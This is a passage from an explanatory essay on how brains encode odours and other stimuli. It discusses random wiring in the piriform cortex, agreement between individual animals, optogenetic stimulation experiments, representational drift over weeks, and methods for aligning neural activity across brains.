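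Noise should increase the number of neurons needed. The simplified version assumes that a neuron responds to an odour every time or never, but real neurons are less consistent. In *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice*, Srinivasan, Daste and colleagues (2023) imaged 285 piriform cells while presenting each of ten odours eight times. For a typical odour, about 4 per cent of the cells responded on more than half the trials, while 43 per cent responded at least once but on no more than half. A large population can average out noise that is independent from cell to cell, but adding more cells would not remove noise that many of them share.

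Evan Schaffer said in a press release from Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, which Neuroscience News republished, that "even the tiniest bit of common experience seems to realign the brains". The simplified version shows how this could be true. If both animals have learned about the same single odour, each animal's readout responds to any other odour according to how similar it is to the learned one, so both animals will rank new odours in the same order.

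But animals also learn things separately. Suppose two animals have one lesson in common, and each has a private lesson of equal weight about an odour the other has never smelled. If the two private odours have unrelated patterns of similarity to the test odours, the correlation between the animals' readouts falls from nearly 1 to about 0.5. With nine private lessons each, it falls to about 0.1. A little shared experience is enough for the readouts to agree if the animals have learned little else, but animals with long and different histories would need much more.

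### Agreement without any lesson

Mittal and colleagues simulated the fly's olfactory system and found that output neurons in different individuals could agree without any training. Their network had 50 input neurons, 2,000 Kenyon cells and one output neuron. Each Kenyon cell received signals from about seven inputs, drawn at random for each individual, and about 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells responded to an odour. The output neuron added up the activity of 1,000 Kenyon cells. Across 100 odours, the responses of Kenyon cells in the same position in two individuals had an average correlation of 0.06, while the correlation for the output neurons was 0.98.

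This works because some odours excite more Kenyon cells than others, whatever the wiring. An odour that strongly activates many input neurons will push many Kenyon cells past their threshold in any fly, and an output neuron that sums enough of them will respond strongly. In the simplified version above, the same output neuron would be useless because every odour activates half the neurons.

Schaffer and colleagues found no agreement between untrained readouts, so Mittal and colleagues reran the code to find out why. The code adjusted each readout's weights to average zero, which made many of them negative. Such a readout cannot measure total activity, because the positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. Without that adjustment, the untrained readouts of two simulated cortices agreed well. The adjustment may be reasonable, since a real cortex has inhibitory neurons that could have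 a similar effect. But Mittal and colleagues point out that the direct connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons are mostly excitatory, so their version seems closer to the fly.

Despite the correlation of 0.98, untrained output neurons in different individuals agree about very little, and what they share is closer to an odour's strength than to its identity. Mittal and colleagues tried pairs of odours that produced the same total number of spikes in the input neurons, activated the same number of them, and gave them the same range of firing rates. All agreement between individuals about such pairs disappeared. It also disappeared when they made the second odour by shuffling which input neuron gave which response to the first. A shuffled odour activates quite different receptors, so a fly might well need to tell it from the original, but this output neuron would not help it do so.

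Recordings from locusts fit this interpretation. Mittal and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values mean that two animals' responses to the same odour are more alike than their responses to different odours. For one identifiable output neuron, agreement averaged 0.34 for pairs of odours at different concentrations (0.1 and 10 per cent), but only 0.17 for pairs at the same concentration. The second figure is still above zero, so differences in concentration do not explain all of the agreement.

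Mittal and colleagues conclude that learning works against agreement, as it did in their simulations. But each simulated individual learned about its own random half of the odours, with a random choice between strengthening and weakening the connections. Learning different things also reduces agreement in the simplified version of Schaffer's model. When Mittal and colleagues ran Schaffer's own simulation, in which both cortices trained on a common odour, the correlations between readouts were above 0.8. The two studies are therefore compatible, since whether learning makes animals more alike depends on whether they learn the same things.

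### Order that random wiring would not produce

If random wiring alone determined the cortex's responses, relations among odours there would be weaker versions of those in the bulb. The Simons Foundation describes a test of this in mice by Sandeep Robert Datta and colleagues. Some pairs of odours fit the prediction, but others evoked more similar patterns in the cortex than in the bulb, which random connections alone could not explain. When the researchers blocked transmission between neurons within the cortex, its responses to those pairs became more like the bulb's. Repeatedly presenting unrelated odours also strengthened correlations in the cortex.

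Experience can apparently reshape the geometry as well as the readout's weights. Two mice that had met different combinations of odours might then differ in which odours they treat as alike, even if they started with identical noses and equally large cortices. In a similar experiment in flies, Hokto Kazama and colleagues found no such reshaping in the mushroom body, a result that fits random wiring more closely.

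The two sides of a single brain show another departure from randomness. Each half of the olfactory cortex receives signals directly from the nostril on its own side, and signals from the other nostril mainly through the opposite half. In *Bilateral Alignment of Receptive Fields in the Olfactory Cortex*, Grimaud, Dorrell and colleagues (2024) used a mask to deliver 15 odours to awake mice, one nostril at a time. They recorded from 1,316 neurons in seven mice, in the front of the piriform cortex and the neighbouring anterior olfactory nucleus.

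In every mouse, more neurons than chance would predict responded similarly to an odour whichever nostril it entered. A decoder trained on responses to odours in one nostril could identify odours in the other about as accurately. The responses still differed enough for another decoder to identify which nostril the odour had entered. Some odour leaked across the mask, but too little to explain the similarity.

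Random connections between the two halves would not produce this result, because they would turn the left half's pattern into a random mixture unrelated to the pattern that the right half forms from its own nostril. Grimaud and colleagues calculated that the correlation would be zero even if the two halves started with identical patterns. To match the recordings, their model needed some connections between neurons on opposite sides that respond to the same odour. In the best fit to the combined data, these connections supplied about 40 per cent of the anterior olfactory nucleus's input from the other side. Separate fits to each of the seven mice gave figures from 10 to 35 per cent.

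They attribute these connections to Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. An odour usually enters both nostrils at once, so it could train the two halves to match. The mouse would not need to have smelled all 15 odours, since about six suitable mixtures were enough in the model. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't manipulate what the mice had smelled. As Grimaud and colleagues acknowledge, any wiring that links the two halves' patterns for the same odour would fit the data.

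*Bilateral and unilateral odor processing and odor perception* proposes a different explanation, that links between mirror-image points in the two bulbs copy an odour's glomerular pattern from one side to the other. Each half of the cortex could then receive the same pattern from its own bulb, without any matching in the cortex. Grimaud and colleagues found little sign of this copying. Of the 42 output cells they recorded in the bulb, only ten responded to odours in the opposite nostril, all by firing less. They used weaker odours than a study that did report matched responses in the bulb, so the copying may still happen under other conditions.

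This is compatible with random wiring from the olfactory bulb to the cortex, which Grimaud and colleagues assume in their own model. But it makes the two halves of one brain a poor substitute for two animals. The halves smell the same things at the same time, and fibres between them can learn to translate one code into the other. Two mice can also share experiences, but they have no fibres between their brains to learn such a translation.

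### What the animals must already have in common

The models explain how random wiring can preserve agreement, but some of that agreement has to come from elsewhere. They first assume that the same odour produces the same input in every animal. Schaffer's argument specifically needs the similarities among inputs to be the same across animals. If a new odour has a similarity of 0.5 to odour 1 in one animal's bulb but only 0.3 in another's, the shares of neurons active for both odours will be 0.33 and 0.30. Adding neurons will make these shares more precise but won't remove the difference between them.

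Roland and colleagues describe the map of glomeruli as stereotyped, but *A Critique of Olfactory Objects* argues that development shapes even the olfactory bulb, and describes the piriform cortex's patterns as contingent associations with an odour. People and mice also vary in their receptors. The models can still hold despite small differences of this kind, but they predict that larger ones will cause disagreements about which odours are alike.

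The other assumption is that both animals learn the same labels, which Mittal's untrained network does not need. If one animal has learned to lick at odour 1 and the other to flee from it, their readouts will generalise to the same new odours but produce opposite behaviour, because the geometry does not favour either label. On a theory like Shea's, the model therefore shows how two animals can extend a shared meaning to new odours, while the original meaning comes from what happened to them during training.

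Choi, Stettler and colleagues (2011) point out in *Driving Opposing Behaviors with Ensembles of Piriform Neurons* that the same odour can attract or repel a mouse, depending on what the mouse has learned. If the meaning of piriform activity comes from experience, a mouse should be able to learn a meaning for activity that no odour has caused. Researchers can test this by activating the neurons directly.

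## Experiments that stimulate chosen neurons

Optogenetics is a method for switching neurons on or off with light. To switch them on, researchers typically use a virus to give neurons in one part of the brain the gene for channelrhodopsin, a protein from green algae. The protein forms a channel that opens in blue light and lets positive charge into the cell, which makes the neuron fire. An optical fibre carries the light into the brain, so researchers can activate the neurons whatever the animal is smelling or seeing.

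Recordings can show that a pattern occurs with a stimulus, but not whether the pattern affects what the animal does. When A smells odour 1 and licks, the pattern (1, 0) occurs, but the licking might depend on other, unrecorded neurons. If A also licks when light produces (1, 0) without any odour, then the pattern is enough to cause the licking. Stimulation could also test for a "gift" case directly. Light that produced (0, 1) should make B lick, because that is B's pattern for odour 1, but should make A do whatever it does when it smells odour 3. Researchers can run a similar test on an artificial network by adding a chosen pattern to its activity and seeing how the output changes.

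### Training mice to respond to light

Choi and colleagues put channelrhodopsin into an arbitrary set of piriform neurons in mice. They then paired light, instead of an odour, with a reward in some mice and a shock in others. After training, the light caused approach in the mice trained with a reward and escape in those trained with a shock.

Choi and colleagues tested whether the mice had only learned to react to the light as something odd happening in their brains. They put channelrhodopsin into two different sets of piriform neurons and trained the mice on each set separately. The mice learned a different response to each set, so they must have been using some information about which neurons were active.

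The neurons' own properties did not determine whether a mouse would approach or flee. On a use-based theory like Shea's, the neurons of two mice that both learned to expect a reward could therefore have the same meaning, even though the researchers had not matched the neurons between the mice.

*Learning-dependent structural plasticity of intracortical and sensory connections to functional domains* reports a similar experiment one stage earlier, stimulating the output cells of the olfactory bulb with light. Four mice learned to associate the light with food, and four others to associate it with a shock. When the light later came on alone, the food-trained mice rushed to the other side of the chamber in 86 per cent of trials, while control mice crossed in 18 per cent. The shock-trained mice crossed in about 2 seconds, while their controls stayed put for at least 20 seconds in 73 per cent of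 trials.

The researchers then examined the olfactory tubercle, which receives signals from the bulb, for a protein that neurons make after they have been active. Food training had increased the number of active neurons mainly in one part of the tubercle, and shock training mainly in another. We would expect this if training had changed the readout. The bulb's map of glomeruli is also much the same in every mouse, so a stereotyped code need not have a fixed effect on behaviour.

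### Effects that need no training

Laboratory mice avoid the smell of a fox even if they have never met one. They are also drawn to some smells, including a component of rose oil, without having learned to associate them with anything good. These reactions seem to depend on the cortical amygdala. Like the piriform cortex, it receives signals from the olfactory bulb, but its wiring is more orderly because fibres from a given glomerulus go to roughly the same area in every mouse.

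Root, Denny and colleagues (2014), in *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odor-driven behavior*, used mice with an altered gene that let an odour tag the neurons it activated. If a neuron in the cortical amygdala was strongly active while a certain drug was in the mouse's body, it permanently began to make channelrhodopsin. The researchers gave each mouse the drug and one odour, and later put it in a chamber where entering one of the four quarters switched on the light. The mice received no training, and a mouse with no preference would spend 25 per cent of its time in each quarter.

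| Odour that tagged the neurons | Mice | Time in the quarter with light | Time in a quarter with the odour itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox odour | 6 | 13% | 4% |
| Rose odour | 4 | 36% | 37% |
| Neutral odour | 6 | 26% | 23–27% |
| None | 3 | 24% | – |

Light on the fox-odour neurons made mice avoid the quarter and freeze more often, and light on the rose-odour neurons attracted them almost as much as rose odour itself did. The avoidance was weaker than with real fox odour, perhaps because the method tagged only about half of the active neurons and the light reached only one side of the brain. The groups differed greatly, though each contained few mice. The two odours also activated almost entirely separate neurons. Only 4 per cent of the neurons tagged during exposure to rose odour were active when the mice later smelled fox odour.

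Root and colleagues also used another light-sensitive protein to silence the bulb's input to the cortical amygdala. In 11 mice, this raised the time spent in the quarter with fox odour from 9 to 23 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance. Six other mice lost their attraction to rose odour. Silencing input to the piriform cortex had neither effect in eight mice, although the light may not have reached enough of the input fibres.

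Choi's mice had to learn what the light meant before it affected their behaviour, but Root's mice responded without training. An untrained response is better evidence of a built-in effect than a trained one, because a mouse might also learn to respond to light on its cortical amygdala.

The experiment shows that the tagged cells have the same use in different mice, but not that the same cells have the same effect in every mouse. Each mouse's response to the odour determined which of its neurons the light would activate, so two mice in the fox-odour group could have had quite different cells tagged. To find a fixed meaning, researchers would have to choose neurons without first looking at how each mouse responds to odours.

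### Neurons at the front and the back

Howe, Chan and colleagues, in *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, found that mice avoided a place when light stimulated neurons at the front of the cortical amygdala and were attracted to it when light stimulated neurons at the back. Neurons at the front mostly send signals to the medial amygdala, and this connection controls aversion. Those at the back mostly send signals to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and this connection controls attraction. A researcher could therefore predict the effect of the light from where it shines, without first working out what individual neurons encode in that mouse.

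The light in that experiment activated thousands of neurons, far more than an odour would. Howe and colleagues therefore tagged the few hundred neurons at the front or the back that responded to fox odour, and repeated the experiment with only those. The mice avoided the light when it stimulated the tagged neurons at the front, but approached it when it stimulated those at the back, even though it was reproducing part of their own response to the smell of a fox.

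Activity in those back neurons does not work as a warning when it occurs alone, although on the crude causal theory it should mean fox odour, or at least include it in its meaning, because fox odour causes it. Evidently, not every neuron in the pattern carries the behavioural meaning of the whole on its own, and a researcher who stimulated only the back neurons would misunderstand what a fox means to the mouse.

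Howe and colleagues imaged 345 neurons in 13 mice, using two attractive, two neutral and two unpleasant odours, and found that each odour activated about the same share of neurons at the front as at the back. This agreed with electrode recordings that Giuliano Iurilli and Sandeep Robert Datta had published in 2017. Root and colleagues did find some sign of the expected pattern, in which unpleasant odours activate mostly front neurons and pleasant ones mostly back neurons, because only unpleasant odours tagged many neurons near the front.

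A decoder could identify the six odours from the activity of the whole population. If the population also encoded whether an odour was pleasant, the decoder should have confused fox odour with the other unpleasant odour more often than with, say, peanut oil, but it did not. Howe and colleagues conclude that the population encodes which odour is present, and that the neurons' connections turn this information into attraction or aversion.

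If the brain simply subtracted the activity at the front from the activity at the back, and every odour activated both ends equally, the result would always be zero and no odour would attract or repel. The brain must be using a finer difference, perhaps in which neurons respond and where each sends its signals. The recordings may also have missed a small difference between front and back, since 345 neurons is only about 27 per mouse. In either case, the decoder's failure to find pleasantness does not show that the mouse's brain cannot extract it.

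### A built-in effect in flies

Insects provide a clearer case because the same neuron is recognisable in every individual. A fruit fly has a pair of giant fibre neurons that run from the brain into the body and trigger its escape response. The review *Tools, methods, and applications for optophysiology in neuroscience* describes how Susana Lima and Gero Miesenböck stimulated them in 2005. They gave the neurons a channel that opens when it binds the molecule ATP, and supplied a modified form of ATP that a flash of light activated. The flash made the flies try to escape, even when they had no heads.

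Someone who knows what these neurons do in one fly can predict what activating them will do in another. A headless fly has no eyes or brain, so its escape can't depend on seeing danger or remembering anything. But this makes it less obvious that the activity means "danger". It could instead be an instruction to jump, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either reading.

Learned and built-in effects may work together in mice. The cortical amygdala is one of the main targets of the piriform cortex, and Root and colleagues suggest that learning could connect an arbitrary piriform pattern to amygdala neurons that already cause approach or avoidance. If so, the light in Choi's experiment might have come to activate some of the same neurons as fox odour does. Two mice could then have unrelated piriform patterns for an odour but similar activity in the cortical amygdala.

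### Recalling a trained pattern in visual cortex

Choi trained mice on activity that the experimenters had invented. Experimenters can also train an animal on an ordinary stimulus, find the neurons that respond to it, and activate some of them. In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) trained thirsty mice to lick when stripes drifted across a screen, but not when the stripes ran at right angles to the first set. In the primary visual cortex of each mouse, they identified a group of about 14 neurons that tended to fire together when the mouse saw the rewarded stripes.

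These neurons lie among others that respond differently, so the researchers used a hologram to aim a laser at single cells. A statistical model helped them find neurons whose activity best predicted that of the rest of the group. Activating only two of these could set off the others. They scored each mouse by how often it licked at the rewarded stripes minus how often it licked at the others, and tested six mice in three ways:

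- When the stripes were faint, activating two of the predictive neurons raised the score from 58 to 83 per cent.
- When the stripes were clear, activating 6 to 13 neurons outside the group lowered the score from 82 to 67 per cent. It also reduced the number of neurons in the group that responded to the stripes.
- When the screen was blank, activating two predictive neurons set off the whole group in only about 5 per cent of trials. Performance was 71 per cent in those trials, against 18 per cent in trials where only part of the group responded.

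The third result is the most striking, but it is weaker evidence than the first two. It compares trials by how the brain responded to the laser, which the researchers did not control. An alert mouse might be more likely both to lick and to have the whole group of neurons respond, even if the group did not cause the licking. The first two results don't have this problem, because the researchers chose when to use the laser. Average performance with a blank screen was also only about 21 per cent, if every trial without a whole-group response counts as a partial response.

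When the mice licked at the wrong stripes, their neurons tended to produce a pattern similar to the one for the rewarded stripes. This resembles the error that A made when odour 4 evoked its pattern for odour 1. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues interpret the group's activity as an internal state of perceiving the stripes, rather than only a response to what is on the screen. But the mice had learned that the stripes came with water, so the activity could also be an expectation of water. The neurons fired before the mice licked or sped up on their treadmill, so they probably did not reflect movement alone, but an expectation would also come before the movement.

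The researchers could strengthen the same trained response in all six mice, but as in Root's experiment, they had to find the relevant neurons separately in each one. They could not have used the target cells in one mouse to work out which to target in another.

### Artificial patterns and coarse behaviour

Light makes many neurons fire together in regular pulses, unlike an odour. Even when the neurons were selected because they responded to an odour, as in Root's experiment, light does not reproduce the order or strength of their firing. Choi's arbitrary sets of neurons probably did not match the pattern for any odour, so it is hard to say what their activity meant after training. Millikan could say that it meant food or danger, but on Neander's theory it may have had no sensory content, since the smell system did not evolve to respond to lasers. Choi's result is therefore strong evidence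 that mice can learn to use arbitrary piriform activity, but only indirect evidence about what the patterns for real odours mean.

Stimulated neurons can also carry a meaning that behaviour does not reveal. Shining light on the neurons for the neutral odour did not affect where Root's mice went, but the mice might still have smelled something. Root and colleagues acknowledge that these neurons could encode qualities of the odour "not discernible in our assays". Similarly, if an untrained mouse ignores light on its piriform cortex, we can conclude only that the activity neither attracts nor repels it.

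Mice can also behave the same way when the light means different things to them. In the olfactory bulb experiment, the food-trained and shock-trained mice both ran to the other side of the chamber, the first apparently to find food and the second to get away. Similarly, rose odour and peanut oil both attract mice, so a mouse that approaches the light could be smelling either, or neither. A better test would be to teach a mouse a separate response to each of several odours, reactivate the neurons for one of them, and see which response the mouse gives.

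These experiments also depend on neurons keeping their roles. Root and colleagues activated the neurons three weeks after tagging them, so the cells that had responded to fox odour must still have been able to cause avoidance. This does not show that fox odour would still have activated all the same cells, which researchers can test only by recording from the same neurons repeatedly.

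## Recordings of the same neurons over days and weeks

Root's tagged neurons could still cause avoidance after three weeks, but not all neurons keep their roles that long. In many parts of the brain, the set of neurons that responds to a stimulus gradually changes while the animal's behavior stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from learning and forgetting, in which performance also changes, and from ordinary variability, in which responses fluctuate around a constant average. With drift, responses move further from the original over time.

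Suppose animal A responded to odour 1 with (1, 0) in March and (0, 1) in April, and licked both times. In March, (0, 1) was A's response to odour 3, so a codebook made from A's March responses would mistake odour 1 for odour 3 in April. Unlike the mismatch between A and B, this error could not be due to differences between individuals.

### Following a cell for a month

If a researcher loses one neuron and records its neighbour instead, the result looks just like drift. Studies of drift therefore depend on good evidence that the cells are the same in every session.

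In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) filmed neurons that glow when active. They located the cells separately for each day by finding pixels that brightened and dimmed together. They matched cells across days by their positions and neighbours, and checked every match by eye.

Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded neurons in mice with electrodes. They cemented a probe with 32 recording sites to each mouse's skull to keep the probe still, and recognised each neuron by the shape of its spikes across the sites. The median correlation between a neuron's spike shapes on the first day and 32 days later was 0.97, whereas the correlation between the shapes of different neurons on the same day was 0.31.

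### A maze the mice already knew

In Driscoll's study, five mice ran through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. They got a reward for turning left if the walls at the start were white, and right if the walls were black. The mice had already mastered the task and performed it almost perfectly for weeks. The team imaged the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps turn what an animal sees into movement. When they silenced this area in other mice, correct choices fell from about 85 per cent to just above chance, so its activity probably matters for the task.

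On a given day, about 29 per cent of the active neurons carried information about whether the trial was white or black. Only about 2 per cent of these neurons did so on every day the researchers identified them. Driscoll and colleagues also modelled how each neuron's activity depended on variables such as the mouse's position, its running and the type of trial. After about 20 days, a neuron whose activity had fitted its model well was more likely to have lost or changed this relation than to have kept it. The population's activity looked much the same from day to day, and a new decoder trained each day performed about equally well.

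Only 4.7 per cent of neurons switched from firing more on one type of trial to firing more on the other, whereas random reassignment would have made 45 to 50 per cent switch. Most of the other neurons that changed either stopped or started distinguishing between the two types of trial. Because so few neurons reversed their preference, a decoder trained on one day still did better than chance more than a week later, although its accuracy declined.

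### Odours in the piriform cortex

Schoonover and colleagues found greater changes in the piriform cortex. They followed 379 neurons in six mice, testing their responses to four or eight neutral odours every eight days. The table gives the share of the variation in the neurons' responses explained by their earlier responses.

| Time between recordings | Share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|
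| Same day | 94% |
| 8 days | 52% |
| 16 days | 31% |
| 24 days | 22% |
| 32 days | 8% |

Fewer than 3 per cent of the neurons responded stably throughout. A decoder using activity from the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff was right 74 per cent of the time on the day it was trained and 33 per cent of the time 32 days later, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The activity pattern for an odour rotated away from its original direction by about 1.3 degrees per day. It appeared to be approaching a right angle to that direction, which is also the angle between the patterns for odours A and B.

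About as many neurons responded to an odour at the end as at the beginning, so they had not simply become less responsive. The changes also don't seem to come from the olfactory bulb, since *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses there over six months. Schoonover and colleagues suspect that the cause is the piriform cortex's disorderly wiring. In the visual cortex, neighbouring inputs come from neighbouring parts of the scene, so a neuron that loses one connection will probably gain another that carries similar information. The piriform cortex has no such arrangement to limit the effect of replacing connections.

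In five mice, the team paired one odour with a shock during a single session. The mice tried to escape from that odour for the rest of the experiment, yet the neural response to it drifted at 1.2 degrees per day, about as fast as responses to neutral odours. Familiarity had more effect than the shock. Responses to odours that the mice smelled every day drifted at 0.4 degrees per day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours, but the rate rose to 1.0 once daily exposure stopped. The hippocampus seems to behave differently, since van der Veldt and colleagues cite a study in which frequent visits to the same place made its responses drift faster.

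### Steadier relations in the visual cortex

Like A and B, one brain at two times may have different patterns but similar geometry. Deitch, Rubin and Ziv (2021), in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, analysed public recordings of mice that had watched the same short films repeatedly, including imaging from nearly 60,000 neurons in three sessions on different days. The pattern for a given moment in a film became less like the original over minutes, hours and days. But the similarities between the patterns for every pair of moments within a session stayed much the same from one session to the next.

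To get enough neurons, Deitch and colleagues pooled cells from many mice into artificial "pseudo-mice", so the result is weaker evidence about any one animal. In *Representational drift under spontaneous activity*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) also reanalysed recordings from mouse visual cortex. They found that tables of similarities from different sessions had a correlation of only about 0.4, but the correlation hardly depended on how far apart the sessions were, so the similarities varied without moving steadily away from where they started.

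A larger study, *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (Peters, Hope and colleagues, 2026), followed six mice for up to 14 sessions over 47 days, imaging over 110,000 neurons as the animals walked around a figure-of-eight maze. The correlation between activity patterns for the same place fell from 0.47 in adjacent sessions to 0.12 in the most distant ones. Visual, motor and two other regions changed at similar rates, and tended to change faster or slower than average in the same sessions. The changes were consistent with a rotation or reflection of the whole set of patterns, like the quarter turn that relates A to B. However, the reward moved from the left side of the maze to the right after the tenth session, so all comparisons between sessions ten or more apart involve slightly different tasks.

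Schoonover and colleagues found no such stability in the piriform cortex. The correlations between response patterns for different odours also changed, until they matched the original correlations little better than if the odour labels had been shuffled. This is surprising if the wiring is random, because replacing some random connections with others should change which neurons respond but not how much two odours' patterns overlap.

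The geometry may have appeared to drift because too few neurons were recorded. The recordings averaged about 63 neurons per mouse, which gives a typical error of about 0.13 in a correlation. The odours were chemically very different, so the true correlations between their patterns may all have been close to zero, with differences smaller than this error. On neighbouring days the same neurons respond in much the same way, so the error is nearly the same and the geometry looks stable. A month later their responses have changed enough that they are in effect a new sample with a new error. The geometry could then appear to drift even if it was constant across the whole cortex. Deitch and colleagues found that the relations looked more stable when they included more cells, which fits this explanation but does not prove it for smell.

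### Neurons that keep their tuning

Some neurons hardly drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues mention monkey neurons that stay selective for faces for months, and bat neurons that keep responding to the same places along fixed flight routes.

Sylte, Muysers and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal tuning to threat exposure remains stable in the mouse prefrontal cortex*, looked for drift in a prefrontal area that helps control responses to danger. They held six mice up by the tail, which mice find very stressful, for a fixed time on days 1, 2, 3 and 9, and imaged neurons on days 1, 3 and 9. Neurons that were more active during this threat than in the home cage tended to remain so on day 9, as did neurons with the reverse pattern. A decoder trained on day 1 could tell threat from home cage with over 90 per cent accuracy on the later days. A second decoder could tell when the mice were struggling and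 when they were hanging still as well on day 9 as on day 1.

This is good evidence that drift is not universal, but it covers only about 40 per cent of the neurons. The rest were not active on all three imaging days, and we would expect drift to make some neurons drop out. Sylte and colleagues also followed the neurons for only eight days. Over eight days, responses in the piriform cortex still had a correlation of about 0.72 (the square root of 0.52), and in the parietal cortex a decoder could still tell two types of trial apart. A threat study lasting a month would be a much better test.

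### Changes in the animal instead of the code

Drift has had critics from the start. Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain* describes a 2013 study which found that the group of hippocampal neurons active in a familiar maze changed over several weeks. The article reports that some scientists wondered whether changes in the smells or sounds around the mice explained the result. Neuroscientists still disagree about drift. About 100 of them voted on claims about it at a four-day meeting described in The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain*, and they reached little consensus.

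Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, reanalysed some of the recordings that Deitch and colleagues had used, comparing responses to a film shown in two blocks more than an hour apart. Responses changed most in mice whose pupil size, a sign of alertness, changed most. They stayed fairly stable in mice that behaved much the same in both blocks. Deitch and colleagues had rejected arousal as an explanation, partly because drift remained after they left out the first few showings, when running and pupil size changed most.

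If Sadeh and Clopath are right, some apparent drift comes from an incomplete codebook. A neuron might respond to a film one way when the mouse is alert and another way when it is drowsy, and both responses might stay the same for months. Someone who recorded only which film was playing would mistake a change in alertness for a change in the code. Brette similarly objects that a codebook depends on conditions the experimenter has held constant or ignored.

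Alertness is a less convincing explanation for changes over weeks. In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, running affected each neuron's preferred stripe angle too little to account for how much that preference changed over several days. Peters and colleagues measured the mice's position, speed, acceleration and the force they applied to the headstage, then statistically removed the effects of these variables from the data. The remaining drift was about a fifth slower.

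Researchers may still have missed something that changes slowly, such as where an animal looks. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) showed 14 people the same photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. The further apart two sessions were, the less alike people's gaze patterns were. The team then dimmed the parts of each photograph that a person had not looked at and fed the result into an artificial network modelled on the primate visual system. The network's activity drifted, although its connections never changed.

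That shows gaze could produce drift, but not that it does in mice, which lack the small area of sharp vision that people direct at objects. Gaze might still help explain why responses to films drift more than responses to simple stripes, which look much the same wherever the animal looks. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* tested this by tracking the pupils of four mice and found no clear relation between eye movements and drift.

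Gaze cannot explain drift in the piriform cortex. A general change in alertness or a failure to track the same cells is also unlikely to explain it, because responses to familiar odours drifted less than half as fast as responses to unfamiliar ones in the same neurons and sessions.

### How a readout could keep up

Drift does no harm if it happens only in directions to which the readout gives no weight. A's readout for odour 1 gives no weight to neuron 2, so if the pattern for odour 1 drifted from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), the readout's input would still be 1.

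Driscoll and colleagues point out that no special mechanism is needed to keep a readout fairly stable as neural activity drifts, because in a large population most directions of change barely affect any one readout. If the activity pattern changes by one unit in a random direction, the input to a readout whose weight vector has length 1 typically changes by 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of neurons, which is 0.1 for 100 neurons and 0.01 for 10,000. This may be why a fixed decoder worked for over a week in the parietal cortex.

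A's readout will eventually fail if the old response fades as the new one grows. It fires for a pattern of length 1 only if the pattern is within about 26 degrees of (1, 0), so if the pattern drifts 1.3 degrees per day, A would stop licking at odour 1 after about 20 days. At the slower rate for familiar odours, this would take about 65 days. On a theory like Shea's, A would then be failing at something it had learned to do, whereas on the crude causal theory nothing would have gone wrong, since the new pattern would mean odour 1 simply because odour 1 causes it.

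The readout could instead keep adjusting its weights. Research led by Timothy O'Leary, described in a University of Cambridge announcement, concluded that parts of the brain may need to keep relearning the signals they receive from other parts. In the University of Cambridge's *Study proposes how changes in the neural code unlock brain’s ‘inner learning’*, Michael Rule, O'Leary's co-author on a later paper, compares drift to the way languages change while people still understand one another.

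Simulations show why some adjustment may be necessary. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studied simple artificial networks whose internal patterns can wander while their outputs stay exactly the same. A decoder trained on the original patterns soon failed, but the network kept working because its later connections changed in step with its earlier ones.

Relearning requires some signal of the right answer. A gets water each time it licks at odour 1, so regular practice could keep its readout up to date, and Driscoll and colleagues suggest that an animal might lose associations it never practises. Schoonover's mice are harder to explain, because they learned about the shock in a single session and kept fearing the odour while its pattern drifted. Their fear may not have depended on the piriform cortex, since the cortical amygdala also receives the bulb's more stable signals. Choi's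 experiment showed that piriform activity can guide behaviour, but not that the same neurons would still do so after a month of drift.

Stable relations between patterns would make relearning easier. Suppose A's patterns drift by the quarter turn that converts them into B's, and A practises only with odours 1 and 3, learning the new weights (0, 1) for odour 1 and (−1, 0) for odour 3. If A's readout for odour 2 takes 0.8 of the odour 1 readout's input plus 0.6 of the odour 3 readout's input, its effective weights become (−0.6, 0.8). These are the right weights for odour 2 after the turn, so A would recognise odour 2 without having smelled it since the drift began.

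The recordings from visual cortex and from Peters's mice suggest that such relations are often available to the brain. Whether the brain uses them is still unknown, because the researchers did not test whether downstream neurons adjust as the patterns turn. The evidence for harmless drift is more direct, since a fixed decoder did work on activity from the parietal cortex, but only for a limited time and with falling accuracy. Some form of relearning seems the most plausible answer for drift that continues for months, though the evidence for it still comes mainly from models.

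## Aligning the activity of different brains with shared stimuli and tasks

The changes that Peters and colleagues recorded over several weeks were consistent with a rotation of each mouse's whole set of patterns. If the patterns in two brains also differ by something like a rotation, a researcher who identified it could translate one brain's activity into the other's, and a decoder trained on one individual would work on the other. To look for such a translation, researchers show two individuals the same stimuli, or have them do the same task, and pair the patterns that occur at corresponding moments. They then fit a mathematical transformation to the pairs, a procedure they call alignment.

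Feilong Lab's *Predicting individualized brain responses* points out that a person's response to a stimulus is much the same each time but differs from another person's, so the differences between brains are not just noise.

### Comparing tables of distances

The simplest method does without a translation. In representational similarity analysis, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014), researchers describe each brain by a table of the distances between its patterns. If **a**ᵢ is the pattern that stimulus *i* evokes in animal A, one common choice of distance is

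*D*ₐ(*i*, *j*) = 1 − cos(**a**ᵢ, **a**ⱼ)

The similarity of two brains is then the correlation between their tables, much as in Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of colour networks.

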